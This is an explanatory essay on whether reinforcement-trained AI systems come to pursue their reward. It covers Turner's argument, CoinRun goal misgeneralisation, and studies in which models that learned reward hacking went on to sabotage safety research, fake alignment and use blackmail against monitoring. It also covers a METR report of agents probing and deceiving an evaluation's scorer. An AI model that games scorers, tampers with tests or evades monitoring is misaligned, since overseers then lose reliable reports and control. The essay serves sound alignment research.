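An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong. Even with adjusted rewards and training, it completed only 7% of the house.

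AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network uses the history so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

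The simulated human matters because the assistant learns to interpret its behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players. Models trained purely to maximise reward built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly, while those that only imitated people predicted well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, and used it to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained in other ways.

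| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions to build with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

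The comparison doesn't include an assistant trained with a reward model, a method Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to this game. The imitation data came from only a few sessions. More importantly, the researchers had a collection of house plans and an exact rule for scoring progress towards each one. The assistant didn't know which plan was right, but its training could use the true reward. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can act usefully without knowing which of an enormous number of goals is correct, if designers can describe the range of goals in advance.

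Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. One model would play a person with a task in mind, and the assistant would receive its reward at the end of the conversation. This would encourage it to ask questions when a request was unclear. For programming, hidden tests could supply the reward, but for most other tasks another language model would judge whether the assistant had succeeded. The assistant could then learn to exploit the judge's errors, as policies do with other learned scorers.

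## Does a system trained on a reward come to pursue that reward?

A designer can specify the reward correctly and still produce a system that pursues something else. Suppose an agent that can see the prizes learns to walk right in the corridor, where the right exit gives a reward of 3 and the left exit gives 1. The designer then stops training and swaps the prizes. If the agent has learned to look for the larger prize, it goes left and gets 3, but if it has learned to go right, it gets 0.81.

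The reward was the same in both cases, and it reinforced the same behaviour, walking right. The cases differ in what the agent aims at, meaning what it keeps steering towards when circumstances change. Nobody could have seen this difference during training, because both aims led the agent to the same exit. An agent might also aim at the reward number itself, and would then tamper with the program that calculates the number if it could.

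### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained system usually won't aim at its reward. His essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from what the reward does during training. In methods such as GRPO, the change that an answer $y$ causes in the network's weights $\theta$ is roughly proportional to

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

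Here $A$ is the advantage of the answer $y$, and the other factor is the direction of weight change that makes $y$ more likely. The reward affects only $A$, so it determines how far the weights move and whether $y$ becomes more or less likely. The network doesn't need to represent the reward.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. The robot has never acted on a thought about the button, so training has no such thought to strengthen. If the bin is in a blue room, every success also happens near a blue wall, but few people would expect the robot to learn to pursue blue walls.

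One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it in training, such as rubbish ending up in bins.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but they typically require the agent to try every action in every situation. Turner notes that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. He also expects an intelligent robot that cares about clearing rubbish to avoid pressing the button that gives it reward, because it could foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

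Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but claims it won't be their main motive. He doesn't claim that reward optimizers are impossible, and he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

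### Why a capable system might seek reward

The robot example depends on the robot not thinking about reward early in training. A language model has already trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges in his essay that he hadn't analysed this case.

Suppose that in 1% of its answers, a model considers what the grader will accept. These answers pass 60% of the time, while its other answers pass 30% of the time. If each round of training reproduced answers in proportion to their pass rates, the odds that an answer involved such thinking would double every round. The share of these answers would rise from 1% to 56% after seven rounds. If both kinds of answer passed equally often, the share would stay at 1%.

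The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether thinking about the grader brings a model more reward than thinking about the task. Thinking about the grader might add little if the grader is perfect, but if it accepts some wrong answers, a model can get more reward by working out which ones.

Training on varied tasks could have a similar effect. Skill at solving mazes doesn't help with writing sonnets, but attention to the reward could help with both. Turner raises this possibility himself and answers that training selects just as strongly for doing each task well.

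His essay also limits its main argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. This limit may not matter much, because a network trained this way can learn to plan internally, and it could plan toward the reward or toward something else.

### When the value function parts from the reward

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, describes another way a system's aims can diverge from its reward. He considers agents that judge plans by a learned value function. The reward arrives only after the agent acts, so the agent must choose plans using the value function's estimates. Training makes these estimates approximate the reward, but they can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried.

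Suppose the designer swaps the prizes, and the agent in the corridor keeps learning but can't see them. At first it still estimates that going right is worth 2.43 and going left is worth 1. If each trip to the right moves its estimate halfway towards the true return of 0.81, the estimate falls to 1.62, 1.22, 1.01 and then 0.91. The agent makes four trips to the wrong exit before it tries the left one.

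The agent can learn from its mistakes in the corridor because they do little harm. Byrnes points out that correction comes too late if the agent plans to copy itself onto outside computers or edit its reward function.

Byrnes finds the clearest examples in people. Someone may refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in his terms changes their reward to match their values. This is sensible for the person, but a designer would find it hard to predict the aims of a machine that did the same.

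Byrnes also thinks that training can make the value function match the reward too well. An AI rewarded when people give it positive feedback might learn that it can force them to do so by kidnapping their families. Stopping training early could prevent this, but the AI would keep whatever aims it had at that point. He adds that a penalty for lying that depends only on visible behaviour punishes getting caught, so it can teach an AI to lie more carefully.

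### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the right end.

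They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. This differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct and the agent scored low on it.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to check how often this would happen by accident, got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only be due to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

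Langosco and colleagues' agent had an *actor*, which chose actions, and a *critic*, which estimated values. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. Although the reward was for reaching the coin, the critic valued reaching the wall and the actor went right.

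More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But designers can add this variety only if they know which features of the training environment might mislead the agent.

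Sometimes the reward does not determine which goal is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices were consistent with the training reward, so the preference for colour over shape came from how the network learned.

IRL has the same problem when several rewards fit the same behaviour. Like Bayesian IRL, Langosco and colleagues' formal definition applies Bayes' rule to the agent's trajectory. They also calculate how likely the trajectory would be if it came from a fixed set of reactions with no goal. In a small grid, routes to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for random routes. The method can therefore separate a wrong goal from a lack of ability. However, a program generated the routes, and the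 calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The CoinRun result is direct evidence that training a system on a correct reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward. It is much weaker evidence about whether a language model that knows how developers train and test it would come to seek a high score.

### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when models learned reward hacking on programming tasks, they also began to misbehave elsewhere. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

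When the Anthropic researchers said in the training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still cheated, but the cheating largely stopped leading to wider misbehaviour. This method is called *inoculation prompting*.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured misbehaviour on ten scales. Two of these tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a system for monitoring it from being introduced, and whether it would frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that learned to cheat scored higher on average than before training. With inoculation prompts, they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

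The checker gave the same reward for cheating with or without the extra instructions. If the models had simply adopted the reward as their goal, the instructions shouldn't have made such a difference. That goal also wouldn't explain the blackmail, which doesn't help a model pass a programming test. The result fits Turner's account better. On this reading, training strengthened a disposition to cheat, and the instructions affected which other behaviors came with it.

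But the effect of the instructions may depend on the model or the set-up. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny's own experiment used one model, with five training runs for each version, and another language model judged the misbehaviour.

The researchers also tried to change the model's view of cheating before reinforcement learning began, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher for misbehaviour (0.37 to 0.55 across four runs) than models trained without the documents or the inoculation prompts (0.25 to 0.36).

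In a further test, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat did adopt those views. They conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change the model.

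### Agents that study the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

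This is much closer to seeking a score than anything in CoinRun. The agents had worked out that a scorer would judge them, and they treated it as something to investigate and deceive. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, based its account on the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable.

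But seeking a passing score in an evaluation differs from seeking the reward used in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from cheating on a task given in the model's instructions. The CoastRunners boat exploited a faulty reward, but it had no instructions to race. A language model that disables a test after a user asks for working code is cheating on its instructions, even if no reward depends on the result.

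Turner's definition of a reward optimizer suggests a clearer test, in which a system chooses between doing the task without credit and getting credit without doing the task. Agents given impossible tasks didn't have this choice. Their behaviour fits an aim of maximising reward, but also one of passing whatever test they face. Both aims are dangerous because either gives an agent a reason to tamper with the scorer.

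Strong evidence shows that a reward doesn't automatically become a system's goal. CoinRun shows this directly, and the effect of the inoculation prompts also supports it. Turner's further prediction, that reward won't be the main motive of capable systems, is less certain, because current language models understand that programs and people score their work, and METR's findings suggest that some will put great effort into influencing the score.

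### Inferring a model's goal from its outputs

If a model's aim can differ from its training reward, developers need a way to identify that aim. One approach is to treat the model as the demonstrator and apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to its outputs.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on models whose training reward they knew. They trained small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired the trained models' outputs with those of the original models and fitted a new reward to score the trained models' outputs higher. In the fitting, ranking a pair incorrectly counted twice as much as ranking it correctly by the same difference in score.

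The inferred rewards matched human labels of text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. Both were slightly more accurate than the reward the researchers had used in training. This is useful for detecting toxic text, but it also means the inferred rewards weren't exact copies of the training reward.

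The method also had help from the researchers, who had already sorted the text by the quality they hoped to find. They used non-toxic outputs from the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs from the original model as bad ones. In a simpler test with short sentences, 75% of the sentences that the inferred reward classified as non-toxic were in fact non-toxic, and this fell to 64% without toxic examples. An investigator looking for an unknown aim wouldn't know how to sort the outputs.

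*IR³* (2026) describes a method for making the inferred reward easier to inspect. The method infers a separate reward network from a trained model's behaviour, then breaks it into features to find and repair those linked to reward hacking. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) also recommends inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for examining what models have learned, and compares it to how people infer each other's motives.

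An inferred reward can summarise what a model tends to favour, and it may reveal an unexpected preference, such as one for very long answers. But more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. If an investigator had applied IRL to the CoinRun agent on its training levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have fitted equally well. The researchers could distinguish the two by moving the coin because they already suspected that the agent might be heading for the coin's usual position.
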